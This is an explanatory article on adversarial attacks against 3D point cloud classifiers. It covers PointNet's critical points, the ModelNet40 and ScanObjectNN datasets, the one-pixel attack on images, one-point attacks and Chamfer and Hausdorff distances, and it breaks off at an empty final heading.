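# Adversarial attacks on 3D point cloud classifiers: from the one-pixel attack to the one-point attack

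## What is a point cloud, and how does a neural network classify one?

An adversarial attack on a 3D point cloud classifier deliberately changes a three-dimensional shape to make a neural network misidentify the object. These attacks grew out of work on images. In 2017, Jiawei Su, Danilo Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai showed that changing one pixel can be enough to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, applied the idea to 3D shapes by shifting a single point until the classifier changed its answer. How much one point can change the answer depends on how the network combines the points.

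A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with an x, a y and a z coordinate. The points trace the surface of an object or a room, with no lines, faces or grid connecting them. Some clouds also carry a colour or a surface direction for each point. Laser scanners (LiDAR) produce point clouds by measuring the distance to surrounding surfaces, and depth cameras do so by recording a distance and a colour for each pixel. Researchers also make point clouds by sampling points from the surfaces of computer-aided design (CAD) models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) calls point clouds the preferred format for many safety-critical applications because the data come straight from the sensor and keep the details of the shape. Self-driving cars, drones and robots all use this kind of 3D data.

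### Why the order of the points must not matter

A computer stores the points as an ordered list, but their order doesn't affect the shape. A cloud of n points has n! possible orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and all of them describe the same object, so a classifier should give the same answer for each. Image classifiers avoid this problem because each pixel has a fixed place in a grid.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) considers three ways to handle the arbitrary order of the points in a cloud. The first is to sort the points before giving them to the network. This works badly because no sorting rule is stable when the points move slightly. A stable rule would have to lay out three-dimensional space along a line while keeping neighbours close together, which is impossible in general. The second is to treat the points as a sequence and train a recurrent network, which processes its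 input item by item, on many shuffled versions. The third is to combine the points with a symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs.

"PointNet: Deep Learning on Point Sets for 3D Classification and Segmentation" uses ModelNet40, a standard set of CAD models in 40 classes, to compare ways of handling unordered points. An ordinary network classified 24.2% of the test shapes correctly when the points were unsorted and 45.0% when they were sorted. A recurrent network reached 78.5%. Among symmetric functions, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the points, averaging gave 83.8% and taking the maximum gave 87.1%, so PointNet uses the maximum.

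### PointNet step by step

In one line, for a cloud P with points p₁ to pₙ, PointNet computes

f(P) = g( maxᵢ h(pᵢ) )

The function h is a small neural network that takes the three coordinates of one point and returns a list of numbers, the point's features. In the basic version, it has five layers, and the last one outputs 1,024 features. PointNet applies h with the same weights to each point separately, so at this stage no point affects another.

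The network then applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. This produces a list of 1,024 numbers, regardless of how many points went in or in what order. The function g, which is the classifier itself, passes this list through two more layers of 512 and 256 units and outputs a score for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

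We can think of a feature as a detector for part of the space around the object. Qi and colleagues plotted 15 randomly picked features and found that different features had high values in different regions. After max pooling, a high value for a feature means roughly that at least one point lies in its region, and the number of points there is lost.

The full PointNet adds two alignment networks, which are small PointNets themselves. One predicts a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms the coordinates into a standard pose. The other predicts a 64 × 64 matrix that does the same for the features halfway through h. Together they raise the accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%.

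### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

Suppose a cloud has four points and h gives only two features, h₁ = x + z and h₂ = 2y. (A trained h is far more complicated, but the pooling works in the same way.)

| Point | x, y, z | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| p₂ | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.6** |
| p₃ | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| p₄ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
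| Maximum | | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In this example, g outputs "lamp" if the first maximum is larger than the second and "cup" otherwise, so here it outputs "lamp". Points p₁ and p₂ supply the two maxima, so they are the critical points of this cloud. Deleting p₃ and p₄ leaves the maxima at 0.9 and 0.6, so g receives the same input.

Non-critical points can also move, and new points can join the cloud, without any effect as long as none of their features exceeds the current maximum. In the example, they must stay in the region where x + z is at most 0.9 and y is at most 0.3, which is called the upper-bound shape. If p₄ moves to (0.4, 0.3, 0.5), its features are 0.9 and 0.6, and the maxima stay the same. A non-critical point can change the answer if it leaves the upper-bound shape. If p₄ moves to (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) instead, its second feature rises to 1.0, the maxima become 0.9 and 1.0, and the answer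 changes to "cup".

Lowering a critical point's feature value has a more limited effect. If p₁ moves to (0.3, 0.1, 0.0), its first feature falls to 0.3. The pooled value falls only to 0.7, because p₃ now has the largest first feature, and the classification stays "lamp".

Qi and colleagues proved the general result that every cloud S has a critical set C and an upper-bound shape N such that any cloud T that contains C and lies within N gets the same output as S. The classifier g receives only the pooled maxima. C consists of one point of S that reaches the maximum for each feature, and N consists of all positions whose features are no larger than the maxima of S. Since T contains C, its maxima are at least as large as those of S, and since T lies within N, they are no larger, so g receives the same input for both clouds.

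The critical set C can have at most as many points as there are features. In the usual setting, a network with 1,024 features takes 1,024 points as input, so the bound allows every point to be critical. The plots in the paper show a much sparser set that roughly follows the skeleton of the object. The theorem assumes that h depends on one point at a time, but in the full network the alignment matrices depend on the whole cloud. To keep the output exactly the same, a changed cloud must therefore also preserve the maxima inside the two alignment networks.

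The theorem helps explain why PointNet stays accurate under random damage. With half of the points missing, its accuracy fell by 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how Qi and colleagues chose the points to keep. With 20% of the points replaced by outliers scattered around the object, its accuracy stayed above 80% if its training data included outliers. Random damage is a much weaker test than an attack, because an attacker chooses both which point to move and where to move it.

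A critical point in this sense may also matter little to the answer. Several layers follow the max pooling, and g may give a particular maximum hardly any weight. Tan and Kotthaus therefore object to earlier attacks that chose their points by tracing which ones survive the pooling. In the four-point example g uses both features, but if it ignored the second one, p₂ would be irrelevant to the answer and still belong to the critical set.

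### Networks that use neighbouring points

PointNet computes the features of each point in isolation, so it misses fine local structure such as an edge or a curve. To capture this structure, *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods. It picks a spread-out subset of points as centres, each time taking the point farthest from those already picked. It then groups the points within a fixed radius of each centre, runs a small PointNet on each group, and repeats the process on the resulting smaller set. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes new features from the pairs: xᵢ′ = maxⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ − xᵢ), where j runs over the neighbours of point i. DGCNN recomputes the neighbours at every layer, using distance between features instead of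 distance in space, so points on two table legs that are far apart can become neighbours. Recomputing the neighbours added about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Both networks still rely on maxima, now over neighbourhoods as well, and in both, shifting a point also affects the features of the points around it.

Later classifiers adopted methods from language models. Point Transformer uses attention to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Point-BERT and Point-MAE are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled shapes before they learn the class labels. Researchers have also continued to develop neighbourhood methods. *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction based on cross-stage structure* (2025) reports overall accuracy 3.9% better than PointNet++ on ModelNet40 and 19.1% better on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans. The difference between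 these gains is largely due to the test sets.

### The test sets

ModelNet40 is the most common dataset for point cloud classification. It comes from ModelNet, which *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced as a collection of 151,128 CAD models in 660 categories. The models were gathered from online libraries and checked by hand. The 40-class version in general use has 12,311 models, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model and scale them to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

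ShapeNet (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) is a larger repository of the same kind. At the time of the 2015 paper, it indexed more than 3 million models, 220,000 of them sorted into 3,135 categories. Experiments generally use far fewer models, often a subset of about 51,000 in 55 categories.

CAD models are complete and clean. Real scans have holes where one object hides another, and pieces of floor or table often come along with the object. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN to measure how much this matters. It contains 2,902 objects in 15 classes, which they cut out of scans of indoor scenes. In its hardest variant they also shifted, rotated and rescaled the box around each object before cutting it out, so that part of the object may be missing and part of the background included. Their accuracies for the three networks,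 in percent, were:

| Network | Trained and tested on ModelNet40 | Trained and tested on ScanObjectNN (hardest) | Trained on ModelNet40, tested on ScanObjectNN (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2 | 68.2 | 31.1 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 77.9 | 32.0 |
| DGCNN | 92.2 | 78.1 | 36.8 |

The last column covers only the 11 classes that the two sets share, and Uy and colleagues removed the background for that test, which if anything made it easier. Wang and colleagues themselves report 92.9% for DGCNN on ModelNet40. An attack's success rate on ModelNet40 describes clean CAD shapes and may not carry over to scans, where these classifiers behave very differently even without an attack.

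### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately modified to make a network misclassify it. An attacker can modify a point cloud by moving existing points (point shifting), adding new ones (point addition) or removing some (point removal). An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong class, such as "toilet" for a chair.

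Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how each class's score changes when a coordinate changes slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the answer changes as the attacker wants, so it depends on which inputs are attacked. Tan and Kotthaus attacked only shapes that the network had classified correctly, since a shape that was already misclassified would count as a success without any change. Transfer is the success of an adversarial example on a network other than the one the attacker made it for. If examples transfer well, an attacker can build them on their own network and use them against one whose weights are secret.

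Three norms measure the size of a shift. Write ηᵢ for the movement of point i.

- The l0 norm is the number of points with ηᵢ ≠ 0, in other words the number of changed points. (Counting changed coordinates instead would give up to three per point; work on point clouds normally counts points.)
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared movements, √(Σ‖ηᵢ‖²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate.

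The l0, l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same two attacks differently. Moving one point by 0.5 along the x axis gives an l0 of 1, an l2 of 0.5 and an l-infinity of 0.5. Moving all 1,024 points by 0.01 along the x axis gives an l0 of 1,024, an l2 of 0.32 and an l-infinity of 0.01. The single-point attack is about a thousand times smaller by l0 but fifty times larger by l-infinity. All three norms compare each point with its own earlier position, so they don't work when an attack adds or removes points. Researchers then use the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, which compare each point with the nearest point in the other cloud.

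## What did the one-pixel attack on images show?

Attacks on image classifiers usually change every pixel slightly and limit the overall size of the change. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) instead changes a single pixel, which can take any colour. The attack changed the classification of 23% to 35% of clean test images, depending on the network, which is lower than the success rate of about 70% it is best known for.

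Let x be an image, e(x) the change made to it, and f_adv the probability that the network gives to a chosen wrong class. The attacker solves

maximise f_adv(x + e(x)) subject to ‖e(x)‖₀ ≤ d

with d = 1 for a single pixel. The usual constraint is ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L, which limits the length of the change and leaves the number of pixels free. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can minimise the probability of the true class instead.

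Su and colleagues describe the attack as a search through thin slices of the space of all images. An image with n pixels is a location in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per pixel. An attack that changes every pixel slightly searches a small ball around that location, while changing one pixel moves the image along a line parallel to that pixel's axis, as far as the pixel's range allows. For an image of three pixels, the one-pixel attack searches three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image, and a two-pixel attack searches three planes.

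This description simplifies each pixel to a single number. A colour pixel has three (red, green and blue), so for a 32 × 32 image the attack searches 1,024 three-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space. With 256 levels per colour, the slices contain about 17 billion images, too many to try one by one.

### Earlier attacks on a few pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is an earlier white-box attack that limits the number of changed pixels. In *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe it as a greedy method that uses gradients to find the pixel with the most influence on the output, changes it, and recalculates the influences. In an example that Su and colleagues reproduce, JSMA changed about 4% of the pixels, enough for a person to notice.

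Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used no gradients. They first picked pixels at random and replaced each colour value with a number p, keeping the original sign (the images were normalised, so values could be negative). They tested 1,000 images from each of several datasets, trying half as many pixels as each image contained. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the answer when p was 100. Values that large can fall outside the valid range, so the result may not be a real image. They call a pixel "critical" if changing it alters the answer, which is a stricter test than the one for PointNet's critical points.

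Their second attack, a greedy local search, keeps all values in range but changes more pixels. It starts with a random 10% of the pixels, tests a change to each, and picks the five that most reduce the probability of the true class. It changes those five, then looks for new candidates in small squares around them, for up to 150 rounds. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's error rate from 16.54% to 97.89%, changing an average of 33 of the 1,024 pixels. Su and colleagues list 97.89% as the success rate, but that mistakenly includes images that were already misclassified. Excluding them lowers the rate only slightly, to about 97.5%.

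Su and colleagues also write that the earlier work had no quantitative results for single pixels. This is too harsh, since Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan plotted such results for four datasets. Su and colleagues' new contribution was a systematic search for one pixel with a valid colour.

### Differential evolution step by step

Su and colleagues ran this search with differential evolution, an optimisation method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate is five numbers that give the pixel's position (x, y) and its new colour (R, G, B). The search uses only the class probabilities that the network outputs, so the attack is black-box.

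1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate (the parent), create a child by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
3. Apply the child's change to the image and ask the network for its class probabilities.
4. Compare the child with its own parent and keep the one that gives the target class the higher probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations. In the targeted attacks, stop early once the target class exceeds 50%.

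A child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't quickly take over the population. This keeps the search spread over different parts of the image. An attack on one target class needs at most about 40,000 queries to the network.

The standard formula for a child is

child = a + F(b − c)

where a, b and c are the three chosen candidates and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. Su and colleagues print a plus sign in place of the minus. An example with a 32 × 32 image shows why that can't be right:

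| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 14 | 18 | 220 | 60 | 30 |
| c | 12 | 22 | 180 | 100 | 50 |
| Child with b − c | 11 | 18 | 220 | 20 | 80 |
| Child with b + c | 23 | 40 | 400 | 120 | 130 |

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. It puts the child outside the image with an impossible red value, and it would double the coordinates even if all the candidates were at the same pixel. With a minus sign, the steps shrink as the candidates become more alike, so the search converges. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) repeats the plus sign but describes the step in words as the scaled difference between two candidates.

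### How often one pixel was enough

The main experiments used three convolutional networks, which classify an image by sliding small filters over it: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. Su and colleagues first took 500 test images per network from a version of CIFAR-10 on the data science site Kaggle. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one of them worked. They later ran direct untargeted attacks on 500 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. The success rates, in percent, were:

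| Network | Kaggle, targeted | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, random search | Original, targeted | Original, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.82 | 68.71 | 49.70 | 3.56 | 22.60 |
| NiN | 23.15 | 72.85 | 41.72 | 4.93 | 35.20 |
| VGG16 | 17.09 | 63.53 | 15.57 | 6.00 | 31.40 |

Some wrong classes were much easier to reach than others. Changing one pixel often made a classifier label a cat as a dog, but rarely as an automobile. In an extreme case, different one-pixel changes made AllConv assign the same picture of a dog to each of the nine other classes, with nearly 100% confidence every time. Allowing changes to three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53% on the Kaggle images.

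Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Changing one pixel changed the answer for 16.04% of 150 images. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, attribute the lower rate to the larger input and richer features. A simpler possible explanation is that the search was too short, since the images had about 50 times as many pixels but Su and colleagues kept the same population and number of generations.

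The comparison with random search is also hard to interpret. Su and colleagues describe 100 random changes per image in one passage, but in another they give both methods 80,000 evaluations, twice the 40,000 that 400 candidates and 100 generations allow. If random search had only 100 tries, differential evolution may have won mostly because it could make far more queries. It would then be more surprising that 100 random changes were enough to fool AllConv on half of the images. If both methods had 80,000 evaluations, the gap on VGG16 (63.53% against 15.57%) is good evidence that differential evolution is the better search method.

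### Why the Kaggle rates are too high

The Kaggle set contains 300,000 images, some of them blurred, rotated, clipped or speckled with bad pixels. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are less confident on such images, which makes the attack easier. They also included images that the networks had already misclassified, and apparently treated the network's own prediction as the true label. Such an image probably lies close to a boundary between classes, so a small change to it can alter the network's prediction.

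Misclassified images can explain only a small part of the difference, though. AllConv classified 86.94% of the Kaggle images correctly before the attack. Even if every misclassified image had counted as a success, removing them all would lower the attack's success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to about 64%, still far above the 22.60% on the original set. Most of the drop must come from the cleaner images or from other changes between the two experiments. Su and colleagues modified AllConv and NiN slightly for the second experiment and cut the targeted search to 300 candidates and 50 generations, so the noise's exact contribution is unknown.

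The networks also ranked differently on the two datasets, with VGG16 the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images and AllConv the hardest on the original ones. Success rates on one dataset are therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

The figures also differ slightly between versions of the paper. One version gives 68.36% in the abstract and 68.71% in the results for the same experiment. It also gives AlexNet's average confidence in the wrong class as 22.91% in one place and 5.53% in another. These differences are far smaller than the gap between the Kaggle and the original images, and the rates on the original set are the ones to use for clean images.

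### One pixel can still be a large change

The attack changes very little of the image but may change that part a lot. On the Kaggle images, the average change per colour channel was between 123 and 145 levels, about half of the full range of 0 to 255. A person may well notice such a pixel, especially against a plain background.

Changing all three channels of one pixel by 123 levels is a smaller change by l2 than changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8 levels (213 against 443), but 15 times larger by l-infinity. The one-pixel attack shows that a large change in one place can fool a classifier. Su and colleagues argue that this result makes a common explanation for adversarial examples unnecessary, namely that many tiny changes add up as they pass through the network. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because networks may have both weaknesses.

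In the 2018 follow-up, Su and colleagues allowed five pixels and penalised large colour changes. The attack minimised 0.25 times the probability of the true class plus 0.75 times the size of the colour change. With F = 0.1, it succeeded on 71.86% of images against AllConv with an average change of about 20 levels, a sixth of the one-pixel figure. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 in a similar setup added only 1.4 percentage points of success and made the changes about a quarter larger. (The abstract pairs the success rates for F = 0.5 with the smaller colour changes for F = 0.1, which makes the attack look slightly better than it was.)

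Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, also limited both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change, because sparse changes are often clearly visible. Differential evolution turned out to be unnecessary too. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparse-RS, a more refined random search, and reported that its untargeted version outperformed all the black-box and white-box attacks they compared it with under a limit on the number of changed pixels. Gradients evidently help little when the hard part is choosing which pixels to change.

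### How a one-pixel change spreads through a network

A filter in a convolutional network covers a small patch of its input, called the receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a single pixel can affect a 3 × 3 area after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured this spread with what they call propagation maps. They ran the original and the attacked image through the network and compared the feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that the filters output. For layer i, the map is

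PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv)

where k runs over the filters and FM^adv is the feature map for the attacked image. At each position, the map keeps the largest difference found by any filter. A second version takes the average over the filters instead.

In a successful attack on ResNet, a much deeper network than LeNet, the difference spread from one spot until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. In places it was nearly as large as the biggest value in the original feature map.

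An attack can fail even when the change spreads far through the network. In one failed attack, the change spread just as strongly as in successful attacks, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%. In another, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Over 1,000 attempts, the average differences for the 318 successes and the 682 failures looked almost the same, though the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the image. Propagation maps therefore show how one pixel can reach the whole network, but not which pixels will change the answer.

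A second experiment gives a better clue. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting only attacks on correctly classified ones, and then applied each successful colour change at a different position. The success rates were:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

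The last two rows cover only images on which the original attack had worked. Moving the change by one pixel still fooled the networks about a third of the time, far more often than moving it to a random place. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spots are receptive fields rather than individual pixels or neurons. Neighbouring pixels do share some of the weakness, but two thirds of the neighbouring changes failed, so the exact pixel also matters. Vargas and Su also suggest that adversarial changes work by drawing the network's attention away from the object, but they don't test this idea.

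### Current image models

Most of this evidence comes from older networks. Morshed and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2026 and reviewed 32 on one-pixel and similarly sparse attacks. Nearly all the experiments used convolutional networks. The review found virtually no standardised measurements on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to relate them, or on the image encoders of models such as CLIP, which link images with text. Nobody knows yet whether these models are more or less vulnerable to a one-pixel change than convolutional networks.

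Recent studies report high success rates, but Morshed and colleagues warn that the studies differ too much in their data, networks and goals for a direct comparison. The rates they list include 83% on CIFAR-10, for an attack that changed five pixels rather than one, and 91% for lowering a medical model's confidence that a tissue image showed signs of cancer. Only four of the 32 studies used highly varied data, and only two published their full code.

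*GreedyPixel* (2025) tests more current models. It introduces an attack that chooses pixels one at a time but can change many of them, and reports high success rates against ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. In the black-box setting, the attack worked less well on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because the query limit let it change only some of the pixels in a large image. Transformers are therefore vulnerable to pixel-by-pixel attacks, but the result gives little indication of how often changing one pixel would be enough.

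## What changes when the unit of attack is a point instead of a pixel?

Shifting one point in a cloud of 1,024 points changes three numbers out of 3,072, just as changing one pixel in a 32 × 32 colour image does. Either way, the attacker searches 1,024 three-dimensional slices of the input space. The three numbers give a position for a point and a colour for a pixel, and the limits on how much the attacker can change them also differ.

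An attack on an image can change a pixel's colour but not its position in the grid. In a point cloud, only the coordinates determine where a point is, so the attacker chooses a point and moves it by changing its x, y and z values.

### Coordinates have no natural limit

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues has about 17 billion options (1,024 pixels × 256³ colours) because colour values have a fixed range. A one-point attack on a cloud of 1,024 points would have exactly as many if each coordinate were limited to 256 values between −1 and 1. But the data format sets no such limit, so an attacker can put a point anywhere. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), Xiang, Qi and Li say that attacks designed for images don't suit point clouds, partly because the search space for new points is very large. They also note that a cloud has no regular grid of values to adjust.

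Tan and Kotthaus tested how much the limit on pixel values matters by running their one-point attack on images. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and attacked one pixel in each of 1,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 1.2% of the images when the pixel had to stay between 0 and 255, the range a screen can display. When the pixel could take any value, the success rate rose to 51.7% and the average change was about 47 times as large.

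The limit on pixel values therefore stopped most of these attacks. It doesn't explain the whole difference between images and point clouds, since the same method succeeded on 98.7% of shapes against PointNet. The 1.2% result on MNIST is also a poor guide to images in general. An MNIST pixel has one value to change rather than a color pixel's three, and the method selects one pixel in advance. Differential evolution, which can try every pixel, fooled networks on 23% to 35% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

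Without a limit on distance, an attack can move a point far from the object. In Tan and Kotthaus's attacks on PointNet++, the shifted point ended up an average of 16.1 units from the nearest original point, while the objects were at most 2 units wide along each axis.

Tan and Kotthaus consider the changes on PointNet acceptable, and they support this by converting the average distance a point moved, 0.845, into grey levels. They divide it by √3 to get 0.488 per axis, which is 24.4% of the range from −1 to 1, or 62 grey levels out of 255. This assumes that the point moves equally far along all three axes. If it moves along only one, the same distance is 42% of the range, or 108 grey levels. The comparison also understates the change to the point cloud, because a pixel with an odd colour is still inside the picture, while a point that leaves the surface hangs in empty space.

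Liu, Yu and Su (2019) say in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that a main problem with 3D attacks is that the changes are easier to notice than in images, because obvious outliers alter the overall shape. Naderi and Bajić accordingly sort attacks by whether the changed points stay on the object's original surface or leave it, a distinction that has no counterpart for pixels.

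Since the data impose no limit, researchers choose their own. Liu and colleagues propose capping each point's movement at the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 attacks and sets a different limit for each type. A shifting attack could change no coordinate by more than 0.16, an addition attack could add 100 points, and a removal attack could delete 200. There is no obvious way to convert one of these limits into another, so a higher success rate for one type of attack may only mean that its limit was looser.

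### Shifting, addition and removal as set operations

Let P be the original cloud and P′ the changed one. If R is a set of points that the attacker takes out and Z a set of new points, the three types of attack are:

- Removal: P′ = P \ R (everything in P except R)
- Addition: P′ = P ∪ Z (everything in P together with Z)
- Shifting: P′ = (P \ R) ∪ Z, where R and Z have the same number of points

Shifting a point is the same as removing it and adding a point at the new position. The usual count of changed points treats these two operations as one change.

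The names vary between papers. Xiang and colleagues call shifting "adversarial point perturbation" and addition "adversarial point generation", and Tan and Kotthaus call removal "detaching". Xiang and colleagues rule out removal so that the points still cover the object's surface, while Tan and Kotthaus consider only shifting.

An attacker who removes points has a finite number of options. A cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024 possible single removals and 523,776 possible pairs, few enough to try them all on a fast network. An added or shifted point can go anywhere in space, so the attacker has to search. In an image of fixed size, the attacker can only change pixel values, which is the equivalent of shifting points. Even a blacked-out pixel has a value, and the network processes it like any other.

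### What max pooling makes equivalent

Let u(P) be the list of maxima that the classifier g receives in a pure max-pooling network, meaning PointNet without its alignment networks. Removing a non-critical point leaves u(P) unchanged, and so does duplicating a point, because the copy has the same features as the original. If the attacker shifts a non-critical point p to a new position q, then

u((P \ {p}) ∪ {q}) = max(u(P \ {p}), h(q)) = max(u(P), h(q)) = u(P ∪ {q})

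where the maximum compares the two lists feature by feature. The last expression is the result of adding q and leaving p alone, so shifting a non-critical point has the same effect as adding a point.

In the four-point cloud used earlier to explain PointNet (with h₁ = x + z and h₂ = 2y), the predicted class was "lamp" as long as the maximum of h₁ was larger than the maximum of h₂. Moving the non-critical point p₄ to (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) changed the class to "cup", and adding a fifth point at that position does the same.

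Shifting a point can also imitate removing one. If the attacker moves the critical point p₁ to p₂'s position, p₁ becomes a duplicate of p₂ and has no effect. The maxima change from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.6, just as they would if the attacker had deleted p₁. In a pure max-pooling network, shifting one point can therefore achieve anything that adding or removing one point can, provided that the cloud has at least one non-critical point.

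It can also achieve more, because shifting a critical point lowers some maxima and raises others in a single step. Here are three ways to attack the four-point cloud:

| Attack | First maximum | Second maximum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove p₁ | 0.7 | 0.6 | lamp |
| Add a point at (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | lamp |
| Shift p₁ to (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.8 | cup |

Neither the removal nor the addition changes the answer by itself, but the shift combines them and does.

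These equivalences also shorten the attacker's search. Moving any non-critical point to a given position gives the same result, so the attacker needs to try only one of them. If 100 of the 1,024 points are critical, the attacker has 101 slices to search instead of 1,024. No similar shortcut exists for pixels, because the same colour change can have different effects in different places.

Other networks follow these rules only in part. The alignment networks in the full PointNet have their own critical points, but they also use max pooling, so duplicate points still have no effect. With average pooling, a duplicate can change the pooled value. For example, the average of h₁ over the four-point cloud is 0.55, and adding a second copy of p₁ raises it to 0.62.

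In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020) start their addition attack by duplicating randomly chosen points, then move the copies. They write that the network treats the cloud with duplicates exactly like the original because the geometry is the same. This is true for PointNet but not for every network they attack. In DGCNN, a copy can replace a different point among a point's 20 neighbours, which may change the features even though the shape is identical.

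### Why ordinary norms need a pairing

To use the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms, we need to know which part of the changed input corresponds to which part of the original. In an image, pixels at the same grid position correspond, but a point cloud has no built-in pairing.

Suppose a cloud has one point at (0, 0, 0) and another at (1, 0, 0), and a program swaps their positions. If we pair the points by their order in the list, both have moved by 1, so the l0 norm is 2 and the l2 norm is about 1.41. The norms are nonzero because the list changed, even though the cloud is still the same set of points.

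In a shifting attack, this is rarely a problem in practice, because the attacker knows where each point started. Addition and removal leave some points without a partner, which is why researchers turn to the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Write

d(p, Q) = min ‖p − q‖, taken over all points q in Q

for the distance from a point p to the nearest point of a cloud Q. The Chamfer distance averages these distances in both directions:

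Chamfer(P, P′) = (1/|P|) Σ d(p, P′) + (1/|P′|) Σ d(p′, P)

Here |P| is the number of points in P, the first sum runs over the points p of the original cloud, and the second runs over the points p′ of the changed one. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest value instead of the average:

Hausdorff(P, P′) = max( max d(p, P′), max d(p′, P) )

Neither formula needs a pairing or equal numbers of points. Swapping two points gives zero under both, and so does adding duplicates.

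The Hausdorff distance also appears in the theory of PointNet. Qi and colleagues proved that a large enough PointNet can approximate any function of a point set that is continuous with respect to this distance. For such a function, two clouds have similar outputs if the Hausdorff distance between them is small enough. This guarantee does not cover a cloud with one distant point, because its Hausdorff distance from the original is large.

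### The same names for different formulas

Tan and Kotthaus use the two formulas above. Kim and colleagues define the Hausdorff distance in the same way, but for Chamfer they take the larger of the two averages instead of their sum, which can be up to twice as large. Some of the figures in the table where Tan and Kotthaus compare their attack with others come from Kim and colleagues. If Tan and Kotthaus copied these figures unchanged, the Chamfer column mixes two formulas, and differences of less than a factor of two could come from the formulas alone.

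Xiang and colleagues measure only from the changed cloud to the original. One direction is enough when the attack only adds points, because every original point is still there and so has a distance of zero in the other direction. They also square the distances, and they prefer the name "Chamfer measurement" to "Chamfer distance" because their quantity does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

The one-way formula fails for removal because every remaining point is also in the original cloud, so the result is zero even if the attacker has deleted half of the object. Ji and colleagues use the one-way Chamfer formula in a benchmark that includes a removal attack, so deleting 200 points counts as no change. Their printed Hausdorff formula also has the minimum and maximum in the wrong order, so it gives a value above zero even for two identical clouds. Their description in words has the right order,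 so this is probably a misprint.

### A worked example with one distant point

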